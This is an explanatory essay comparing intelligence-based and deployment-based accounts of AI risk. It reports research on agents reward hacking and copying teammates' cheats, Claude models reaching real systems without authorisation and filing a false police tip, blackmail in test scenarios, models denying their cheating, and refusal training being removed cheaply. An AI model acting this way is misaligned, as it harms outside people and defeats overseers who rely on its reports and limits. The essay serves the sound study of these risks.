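AISI told the models to break into Zero Energy, so its results measured ability. But an AI sometimes breaks rules when nobody has asked it to, and this might depend on the model or on its setting. Researchers have begun to run two of the comparisons proposed earlier, testing different models in one setting and one model in different settings.

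Much of this research concerns reward hacking, in which a system gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the work. For example, an agent told to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests.

### Twenty models in one setting

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often 20 models cheat in the same 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space on a shared system. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

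| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four models that anyone can download | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The figures for individual models are uncertain. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, for instance, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best few models could easily be wrong. But chance can't plausibly explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table, and since the scenarios were the same for every model, most of that gap must come from differences between the models.

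It is harder to tell whether the ranking follows capability or training. Some of the strongest models available cheated least, but that may be because they could do more of the tasks honestly and so had less reason to cheat, rather than because capability makes models more honest. Suppose two models both cheat on half of the tasks they can't do honestly. If one can do 95% of the tasks honestly and the other only 40%, the first will cheat on 2.5% of all tasks and the second on 30%, even though they are equally willing to cheat.

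Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% with Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5, but a new version is usually trained differently as well as being more capable, so greater capability may not explain the drop. Fable 5.2 is more capable than Opus 5.5 and did no better.

A test of a different kind of misbehaviour had the opposite result. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked forbidden targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. (A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or services that the target relies on.) The attacks were simulated, and AISI had switched off the filters meant to block them. Even so, the result suggests that greater capability doesn't reliably improve behaviour.

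Models also rank differently on different kinds of misbehaviour. Google's newest models were among the best on Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material an agent reads. A company choosing a model would therefore need to know which kind of failure worried it most.

### One model among different teammates

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) mostly kept the model the same and changed what it could see of other agents' work. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of which used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and recorded each experiment's design and predictions in advance.

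Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade agents to write code that got around the tests, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. This design avoids the difficulty with Gray Swan's scores, because no agent, however skilled, could pass every test without breaking the rules.

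Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams, where they could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the tests, including the faulty test. Among agents who saw a cheating submission labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

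Some problems may lead to more cheating than others, in which case teammates could cheat without influencing each other. Vaid also ran experiments that avoid this confound by controlling which cheats appeared in the record. One varied the number of accepted cheats.

| Model | Cheating with no accepted cheat in the record | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
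| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's 44% is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone, probably because of one sentence in the instructions. In another experiment, Vaid told agents that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. With nothing in the record, 30 of the 68 agents given that sentence cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 agents not given it.

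An accepted cheat might encourage other agents to cheat because it looks like permission or because it shows them how. Vaid found evidence for both. When agents read in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw these cheats still cheated.

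Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see its six neighbours' latest code without labels. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. On the first problem, cheating among the others rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Since Vaid planted only the first cheater in each network, this gap is weaker evidence of copying than the results of the experiments with controlled records. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

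These results support the deployment view, because Vaid greatly changed the agents' behaviour without making them more capable. They also show a weakness in the earlier loss formula, which treats the chance of a harmful action as fixed. A company that tested Luna agents one at a time would expect about 7 in 100 to cheat. If those agents shared a record with an accepted cheat in it, more than 90 might cheat.

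But the effect depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. With 84 cases, its true rate of cheating could still be as high as about 3.5%, but that would be far below Luna's rate. Vaid suggests that training may partly explain the difference. He also warns that which models cheat more may depend on the setting, because other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

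Instructions can change a model's behaviour even when it works alone. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 hacking tasks with three different prompts. The strictest prompt listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, though some of what remained shifted from searching the web to probing the testing system. Four models seemed to cheat more because of stricter wording, but some of those increases could be due to chance, since each model had only 23 tasks per prompt.

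### When agents reach real websites

An agent that cheats in a simulation only spoils a test score, but the same behaviour can affect people who have nothing to do with the test if the agent is connected to the internet.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
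- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- It got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal.

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5 places it in the company's "small, fast model class". Filling in a web form doesn't take much intelligence. The model could send the tip because it had live internet access and could submit information as well as read it.

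The tip was marked as spam, but Fortune reported in October 2026 that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Requiring a person to approve each form could have stopped the tip before it reached the police. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations, which prevents the model from sending such tips during them without making it less capable.

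More serious incidents took even longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had mistakenly connected the test to the real internet. One incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the relevant ones.

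Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. Most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the model had no chance to do this kind of harm in them. The search therefore doesn't show that Claude misbehaves only once in every hundred million opportunities.

AISI's tests of another model, Claude Mythos 5, give a better idea of what can happen when a model has access. AISI had deliberately connected it to the internet for a hacking exercise, with its usual safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. It took no such action in the other 34 runs, where it had the same abilities and the same kind of access, so access made the harm possible without making it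 certain.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the July and August incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

### Habits from training

A willingness to do harm is a disposition, meaning something a system tends to do in a certain kind of situation. It is distinct from the system's capabilities and from how the system is deployed. One accountant may steal from a company while another with the same qualifications and the same access to its money does not. AI models get many of their dispositions from training.

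Some tests of Claude models suggest that developers can change a model's dispositions without making it less capable. Lakshana N reports in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* that Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in up to 96% of cases in scenarios designed to tempt it, while Haiku 4.5 never did in the same evaluation. Anthropic credits changes in training, including better examples of conversation and a wider range of practice environments. Haiku 4.5 could probably have thought of blackmail, since any recent model can easily write a threatening message.

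However, the same model sent the false tip to the police. Training had apparently removed one kind of misbehaviour, at least under test conditions, but it didn't make the model behave well in every setting.

Training can also teach a model to misbehave. If a developer rewards a model for passing tests, and some tests are faulty, the model is rewarded for cheating. Faisal cites research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one programming test.

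Both views depend on assumptions about models' dispositions. The intelligence view holds only if bad dispositions are likely and hard to remove, because a brilliant system that has no wish to resist people won't try to out-plan them. The deployment view assumes that dispositions are unpredictable enough that limits on permissions are still worthwhile. Gray Swan's results suggest that a company could also greatly reduce cheating by replacing a model that cheats in 62.8% of runs with one that cheats in 0.8%. The permissions could stay the same, and the new model might be more capable.

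Scale would still matter after such a change, because even a rate of 0.8% means a lot of cheating across a million copies.

### Wrong goals and random errors

A model could misbehave because it consistently pursues the wrong goal or because it behaves erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which of these better describes AI failures. They ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and divided their errors into bias, which is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance, which is how much the results differ from run to run. For numerical answers:

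average squared error = bias² + variance

They call the share of the error that comes from variance "incoherence". Suppose three agents must each send a supplier $100.

| Agent's payments | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always $110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| $90 half the time and $110 half the time | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| $100 half the time and $120 half the time | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |

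The agent that always sends $110 acts as if it had a slightly wrong goal, while the one that alternates between $90 and $110 is right on average but unreliable.

Hägele and colleagues found that, across the tasks and leading models they tested, failures became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning and acting. Larger models tended to be more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard ones they were often at least as incoherent as smaller models. The researchers concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than steady pursuit of an unintended goal.

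This conclusion favours the deployment view. Takeover requires a system to pursue the same end through many steps, which would be difficult for an erratic system. Erratic errors are also easier to reduce from outside. Averaging ten independent runs reduces the variance to a tenth of a single run's, but leaves any bias unchanged. People have to compare the runs before acting, because averaging can't undo an action such as deleting a database.

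Consistent errors would give more support to the intelligence view, but they don't prove that a system has a dangerous goal. For example, every one of Vaid's Luna agents cheated after seeing three accepted cheats, but they were only copying a way to pass a test, which is very different from planning to take over the world.

A high incoherence score can also be misleading, because it measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not the amount. Suppose a model's error starts as 50 from bias and 50 from variance, and a better version reduces these to 5 and 15. Incoherence rises from 50% to 75%, even though variance has fallen by more than two-thirds. The score also depends on which results the researchers measure. A burglar who tries a different window each night would seem inconsistent if they recorded which window he chose, but not if they recorded whether he tried to break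 in.

### Much more capable systems

Researchers can count cheating only when they recognise it. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in one AISI study cheated on hacking tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. The testers still found the cheating, but a much more capable system might cheat in ways they would miss, or recognise the test and behave better than usual.

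The measured rate could then be far too low. If testers catch 90% of a model's cheating, a measured rate of 0.8% means a true rate of about 0.9%. If they catch only 10%, the true rate is 8%.

The agents in these experiments could also gain very little power. Vaid's agents could gain only a passing mark on a programming problem, and Opus 5.5's refusal to cheat for one is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do if it could permanently escape human control. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about Bob, the mock dictator. Cheating is also limited evidence of danger, since a model that cheats to pass a test might not seek power.

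The trend towards incoherence may not continue either. Systems that notice and correct their own mistakes do better on long projects, so developers have a strong commercial reason to make models more consistent. If they succeed, the same training could make an AI more reliable at useful work and more persistent in pursuing a bad goal.

Comparing models of different sizes that had the same training would give better evidence. If misbehaviour rose steadily with size, there would be good reason to worry about the next model. If it fell, researchers would still need to check, perhaps by examining the models' internal reasoning, whether the larger ones were behaving better or only hiding more of their misbehaviour.

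## How much power extra intelligence gives

An AI that hides its misbehaviour is much more frightening if extra capability would also give it much more power. People who disagree about how much power it would gain often argue from the same example, the difference between humans and chimpanzees.

### Better brains or better teachers

Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains. There are more than eight billion humans and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, whose survival depends largely on what humans do to their forests. If a modest mental advantage explains this dominance, as Bostrom argues, an AI with a similar advantage over us might leave us about as powerless as chimpanzees are.

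In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich credits human success mostly to culture. He argues that people aren't individually clever enough to survive in most of the places they live, and that they depend on knowledge earlier generations built up. In 1861 the explorers Burke and Wills starved beside an Australian creek where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers had eaten nardoo, a local fern, but had skipped some of the steps the Yandruwandha used to make it safe. They were presumably as intelligent as the Yandruwandha, but they hadn't learned how to prepare the plant.

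Henrich also discusses an experiment in which two-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but were far better at learning from a demonstration. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related point by comparing modern humans with their biologically similar ancestors. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, and for more than 95% of that time nobody farmed.

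*AI is Not Normal Technology* asks how people developed technology, if not through intelligence. This is a good objection. Chimpanzees have had as long as we have to develop technology, and some learn from their elders to crack nuts with stones, but they have built very little on that skill. Some mental difference was probably necessary before knowledge could start to accumulate. After that, human power grew enormously with little change in the brain.

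If humans became powerful mostly through culture, a lone AI genius is less of a threat than Bostrom's comparison suggests, but a large population of AIs could be more of one. Suppose one person in a thousand invents a better fish hook in their lifetime. An isolated band of 50 people would get a better hook about once in 20 generations, and could lose it if the inventor died before teaching anyone. A country of ten million would get 10,000 such inventions per generation, and only one would have to spread.

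AI could spread its inventions even faster. A medical student takes years to learn what a professor already knows, but a developer can copy a trained model in minutes. Models also start with a large part of humanity's written knowledge, so they wouldn't have to repeat the 300,000 years. Henrich's account is therefore a better argument for worrying about scale and easy copying than for not worrying at all.

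When one copy of an AI learns something on a job, other copies don't learn it unless someone saves the lesson or retrains the model. Narayanan and Kapoor write that much of what organisations know is unwritten, and that many organisations won't share their data with AI companies. An AI might have to learn such things separately in each hospital or factory, as a new employee does.

### Can AI forecast better than people?

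In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams, at either forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They reasoned that so much of the outcome depends on chance that skilled people are already close to the best anyone can do.

The forecasting site Metaculus has been testing something close to the first prediction since 2024. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots, and hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is:

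100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

Both probabilities are those assigned to the outcome that occurred, so a score below zero means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the averages.

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
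| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots would score −20 if they gave the right outcome a 41% chance when the professionals gave it 50%, and −0.26 if they gave it 49.9%. The summer difference is far too small to distinguish from chance, although humans still took the top four places when Wilson ranked everyone individually. Adding weaker bots didn't help. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

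A second comparison suggests much the same. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked slightly above them on questions taken from prediction platforms.

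Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made those predictions in 2024, mostly working alone, and that few of the questions resemble the geopolitical problems its clients ask about. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges that the old baseline is a weakness. The AI systems may also be relying on human work, since an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. The pseudonymous forum writer Dominus (2026) calculated that, as of August, none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters, human or AI, had reliably beaten the market price.

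Narayanan and Kapoor's first prediction has therefore held so far, but now only narrowly. Robert de Neufville, who works with a company that makes an AI forecaster, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that he now thinks AI forecasters are close to human performance, which he didn't think a year earlier. Both sides would expect parity at this point. If humans are near the limit, AI should level off about here, and if they aren't, it should soon pass them.

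### How much room is left at the top

Some evidence suggests that nobody will ever forecast much better than people do now. In a 2010 study of American football games and film revenues, prediction markets were only 3% to 6% more accurate than simple statistical models. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that sports leagues deliberately keep games unpredictable, for instance by limiting what teams can spend on players. Skilled forecasters on Metaculus, where most questions aren't about sports, beat a constant guess of 50% by about three times as much as the sports markets did.

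Astral Codex Ten then makes three rough estimates of how good the best possible AI forecaster would be, based partly on how far chess programs have surpassed the best human players. If a prediction market gives a 50% chance to something that later happens, the best possible AI would on average have given it 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on the estimate. These estimates are guesses that rest on other guesses, but they are useful because they put numbers on "far better than human".

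An edge like this helps someone much more if they can use it repeatedly. A gambler who wins 54% of even bets has a 54% chance of being ahead after one bet, but more than a 99% chance after a thousand. An AI could therefore get rich from a small advantage in forecasting, but the outcome of a single attempt to seize power would still be very uncertain.

Even the amount of money an AI can make is limited. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a company founder says his AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a site where people bet on future events. He said it couldn't multiply its money that much again, because it had already taken the easy money and similar AIs were now competing for the rest.

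AI can also change forecasting without becoming more accurate. The same article describes a forecast that took five minutes and cost $8, whereas a team of human superforecasters might take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. At $8 per forecast, a government or a criminal could ask for one before every decision. This advantage comes from speed and cheap copying, as we would expect on the deployment view.

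### Changing minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion to date. 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

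The researchers could then compare the effect of a bigger model with the effects of training and instructions.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size as the older one | 3.5 |
| Picking each reply with a second model trained to predict what persuades (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
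| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive, but the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power was 3.2 points, less than the difference between two versions of GPT-4o. The reply-picking method made a model with 8 billion parameters about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Someone who wanted a persuasive AI would therefore not need the most capable one.

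The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. But the false claims didn't seem to cause the added persuasion, since telling another model to make things up led to more false claims without making it significantly more persuasive.

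A later study did compare AI with skilled people. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the same AI narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

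The researchers eliminated the AI's advantage over the coached debaters by making it write at roughly human length and speed. The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write each 54-word reply, while the AI had produced 294 words in under a second. Under the new limits, the AI also made fewer factual claims in each conversation, about 12 instead of 37.

This is unusually direct evidence for the deployment view, since the same models lost their whole advantage when the researchers limited the length and speed of their output. Intelligence still matters somewhat, because a system needs 37 relevant things to say before it can say them quickly. But inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

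The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers surveyed again after five to ten months. It might last longer if people talked to the same persuasive AI every day, which the study didn't test.

### Acting against one's own interest

These results don't refute the second prediction, because a person who agrees slightly more with a housing policy hasn't acted against their own interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, since people often give to charity voluntarily. Hackenburg and colleagues also measured donations, and AI raised about 15 pence more from each £1 bonus than professional fundraisers did. But the same criticism applies, because £1 is a small sum and the donation goes to a good cause.

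The nearest evidence is about manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites experiments by Sabour and colleagues in which AI systems with hidden aims steered people toward harmful financial and emotional decisions. Criminals also use AI-generated material to get people to send them money, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But human swindlers do both, so neither finding tests the prediction that AI wouldn't do them meaningfully better than trained people. A proper test would compare an AI with skilled con artists and let the victims lose real money, which no ethics committee should allow.

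Changing people's opinions may also get them to act against their interests more easily than the distinction between the two suggests. Victims of investment fraud usually think the investment is good, so a swindler only has to change a belief to get their money, and AI is now very good at changing beliefs. Their main protection is that people check more carefully when they have more to lose, but nobody has measured how well this works against an AI that can answer every doubt in a second.

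### Mathematics

Extra ability has brought much clearer gains in mathematics. In June 2026, Howlett reported in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best model had solved six or seven of ten new research-level problems. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found while working with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), the proof extends to a more general version of the hypothesis.

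Speed alone doesn't easily explain these results. Mathematicians had more than 160 years to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and a fast but poor mathematician would only have produced wrong proofs more quickly. *AI is Not Normal Technology* had already used theorem proving as a counterexample to Narayanan and Kapoor, who see speed as the main human limitation. However, other mathematicians announced a proof of the general version on the same day, without using AI. The best mathematicians were evidently close to the answer, so this result doesn't show that AI is far ahead of them.

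Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case. A proof is either right or wrong, chance doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, and nobody has to build anything. A model can try an idea, find the mistake and try again thousands of times a day.

Success in mathematics also doesn't give anyone much power directly. A proof about prime numbers changes nothing outside mathematics until someone finds a use for it. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise this gap between capability and power.

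### Novices in a laboratory

The results were very different when people had to carry out an AI's advice by hand. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices tasks in a real laboratory that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Some could use the internet and AI models from mid-2025, and the rest could use only the internet. About 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

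This result shows that good advice was not enough to turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. The models of the time already scored well on written biology tests, but a novice with a correct written answer can still have unsteady hands or contaminate a dish without noticing.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit, so it doesn't show that AI was useless. If AI had doubled the success rate from 7% to 14%, about ten people in the AI group would have finished instead of five, and a difference that small could well be due to chance. The novices with AI also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of those differences was statistically significant either.

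The trial is even weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. A better model might notice a mistake in a photograph of the dish, or suggest a simpler procedure with fewer chances to go wrong. But it won't make cells grow faster, and a novice still has to do the work. Only repeating the trial with newer models would show how these effects balance. The original trial also tested people following known procedures, so it doesn't show how much AI would help a trained biologist, or whether AI could design the kind of new weapon that Yudkowsky describes.

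### Where extra intelligence pays

Extra ability seems to help most where a system gets quick feedback on whether it was right, chance matters little, and no physical work is needed.

| Field | Feedback | Role of chance | Physical work | What AI has gained so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Fast and reliable | None | None | Proofs of famous open problems |
| Predicting the shapes of proteins | Good, from past experiments | Small | Already done | A large lead over earlier methods |
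| Forecasting world events | Slow | Large | None | Roughly equal to the best people, but far cheaper |
| Political persuasion | Fast in experiments, slow in real life | Moderate | None | A clear lead that depends on speed and mostly fades |
| Laboratory biology for novices | Slow | Moderate | A lot | No significant benefit from mid-2025 models |

*AI is Not Normal Technology* says that human methods for predicting protein structures had stalled at about 40% accuracy when the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. But AlphaFold still depended on physical work, because it learned from many thousands of structures that scientists had spent decades working out in laboratories.

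This pattern comes from only a few fields, and the newest models are too recent for their effect on the slow ones to be clear. If the pattern holds, Bostrom's six superpowers won't all grow at the same rate as AI improves. Extra intelligence should help a great deal with hacking and some AI research, because both happen inside computers and give quick feedback, as the tests on simulated company networks suggest. It should help less with long-term strategy, which, like forecasting, depends on how other people react, and with new weapons and factories, which require physical experiments.

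Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a clever system would choose the route where its advantage is greatest. It wouldn't need to predict elections if it could break into a bank, and it could pay people to do the physical work. This reply is strong for the early stages of a takeover, when an AI mostly needs money and computers, but weaker for the later stages, when the AI would have to defeat organised opposition and couldn't avoid the unpredictable, physical parts of the world.

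People can also remove some of these limits. If a company connects a model to a laboratory run by robots, the model no longer depends on a novice's manual skill. It can run hundreds of experiments at once and learn from each result, though the cells would still take days to grow.

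## Measures that limit capability

People who think the danger comes from intelligence want to stop or slow work on stronger AI systems. They expect that a system able to out-plan its makers would get past any restrictions added later, so they would rather nobody built one until researchers know how to make it safe.

Later safeguards can also be removed. Developers train today's models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with a copy of a model can train it to stop refusing. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who did this to Llama 2-Chat 70B, one of Meta's open models, for less than $200 of computing. Making a weak model highly capable costs far more, so a thief cannot cheaply undo a limit on capability.

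### Counting computation

A developer can't test a model before training it, but can estimate how many arithmetic operations the training will take. For a standard language model, this is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. This number can stand in for ability because, among models trained with similar methods, those trained with more computation have generally been more capable.

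Computation is also easier to control than software. Aguirre's chapter *How to not build AGI*, in *Keep the Future Human*, compares AI chips to enriched uranium. Software costs almost nothing to copy, but advanced chips are scarce, expensive and extremely hard to make. Only a few large companies supply them, so governments could check compliance with a limit on computation if those companies cooperated.

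Aguirre proposes two caps. The first limits the total computation behind any output of a model to 10²⁷ operations, and the second limits the speed of any system to 10²⁰ operations per second. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so about 100,000 of these chips running at full speed would reach the second cap. They would reach the first cap in just under four months.

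Developers could easily get around a cap that counted only a model's final training run. The rules in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* therefore also count most of the earlier computation that influenced the model. The numbers below are invented examples.

| How the developer made the model | What counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trained it on human-written text | Its own training | 6 × 10²⁶ |
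| Trained an existing model further | The original training, the extra training and any computation that prepared the data | 6 × 10²⁶ + 10²⁵ = 6.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Distilled it, by training a small model on a larger one's answers | The training of both models | 2 × 10²⁶ + 9 × 10²⁶ = 1.1 × 10²⁷, which is over the cap |
| Trained ten versions, from which people chose one | Only the chosen version | 10²⁶, though all ten took 10²⁷ |

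Aguirre would enforce the caps with security features like those that stop a thief from unlocking a stolen phone. A chip could connect only to approved chips, or could need regular permission to keep working. The United States would first halt training runs above the cap and register those above 10²⁵ operations. It would then negotiate an agreement with China and other countries, and an international agency could lower or raise the cap later.

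The second cap limits speed and scale as well as capability. If each human-level AI needs 10¹⁴ operations per second, which is Karnofsky's figure, a single connected system could contain at most a million copies. But the cap applies to each system, so a company could still run many separate systems of that size.

Aguirre calls computation a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. He doubts that a cap on computation would prevent seriously disruptive AI unless the cap were quite low, so he would add licensing and stricter liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

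### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

AI companies' own safety frameworks mostly measure ability directly. A company names a dangerous ability, such as hacking, and decides in advance what level would require more safeguards. It then tests each new model, and if one reaches that level, the company has to add the safeguards before going further. At OpenAI's "Critical" level, for example, the company has to halt further development until the safeguards are in place.

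A threshold like this has a clear advantage over a compute cap because it applies however little computation a model needed. But a company can test a model only after building at least part of it. Aguirre warns that once a system is finished, there will be enormous pressure to use it and others will have a reason to steal it. Testing can be dangerous too, as the Hugging Face incident showed. A very capable model might also deliberately do badly on the test.

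### Anthropic's six-week delay

A company can avoid some of these problems by setting conditions before training starts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies must improve capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Two months later, he announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

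*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation for the pause. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time. It wanted to improve both, including the protection of model weights, the numbers someone would have to steal to copy a model. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

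Anthropic has postponed one training run by six weeks, which the AI Futures Project estimates will delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives this as the median result of the group's computer model and thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic has not paused the research that feeds into the run, so the run can use the ideas and experiments from those six weeks when it starts.

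Amodei also proposed a waiting period after each new frontier model, during which a company could not use the model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lifland modelled the effects, as did Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, who used the AI Futures Project's model. ("ASI" means artificial superintelligence.)

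| Measure | Lifland's estimated delay | Gould and Bostock's estimated delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research, 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait after every new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

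The 14-day wait has a larger effect than the six-week delay because it applies to every new model. Its effect is still modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which Gould and Bostock say is only slightly behind.

These estimates depend on a model built by people who expect AI to speed up AI research dramatically. If progress depends more on large training runs than they think, the six-week delay could matter more. Slowing capabilities also wasn't Anthropic's main reason for the delay. If better security stops someone from stealing the next model, the delay will have been worthwhile even if it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two days.

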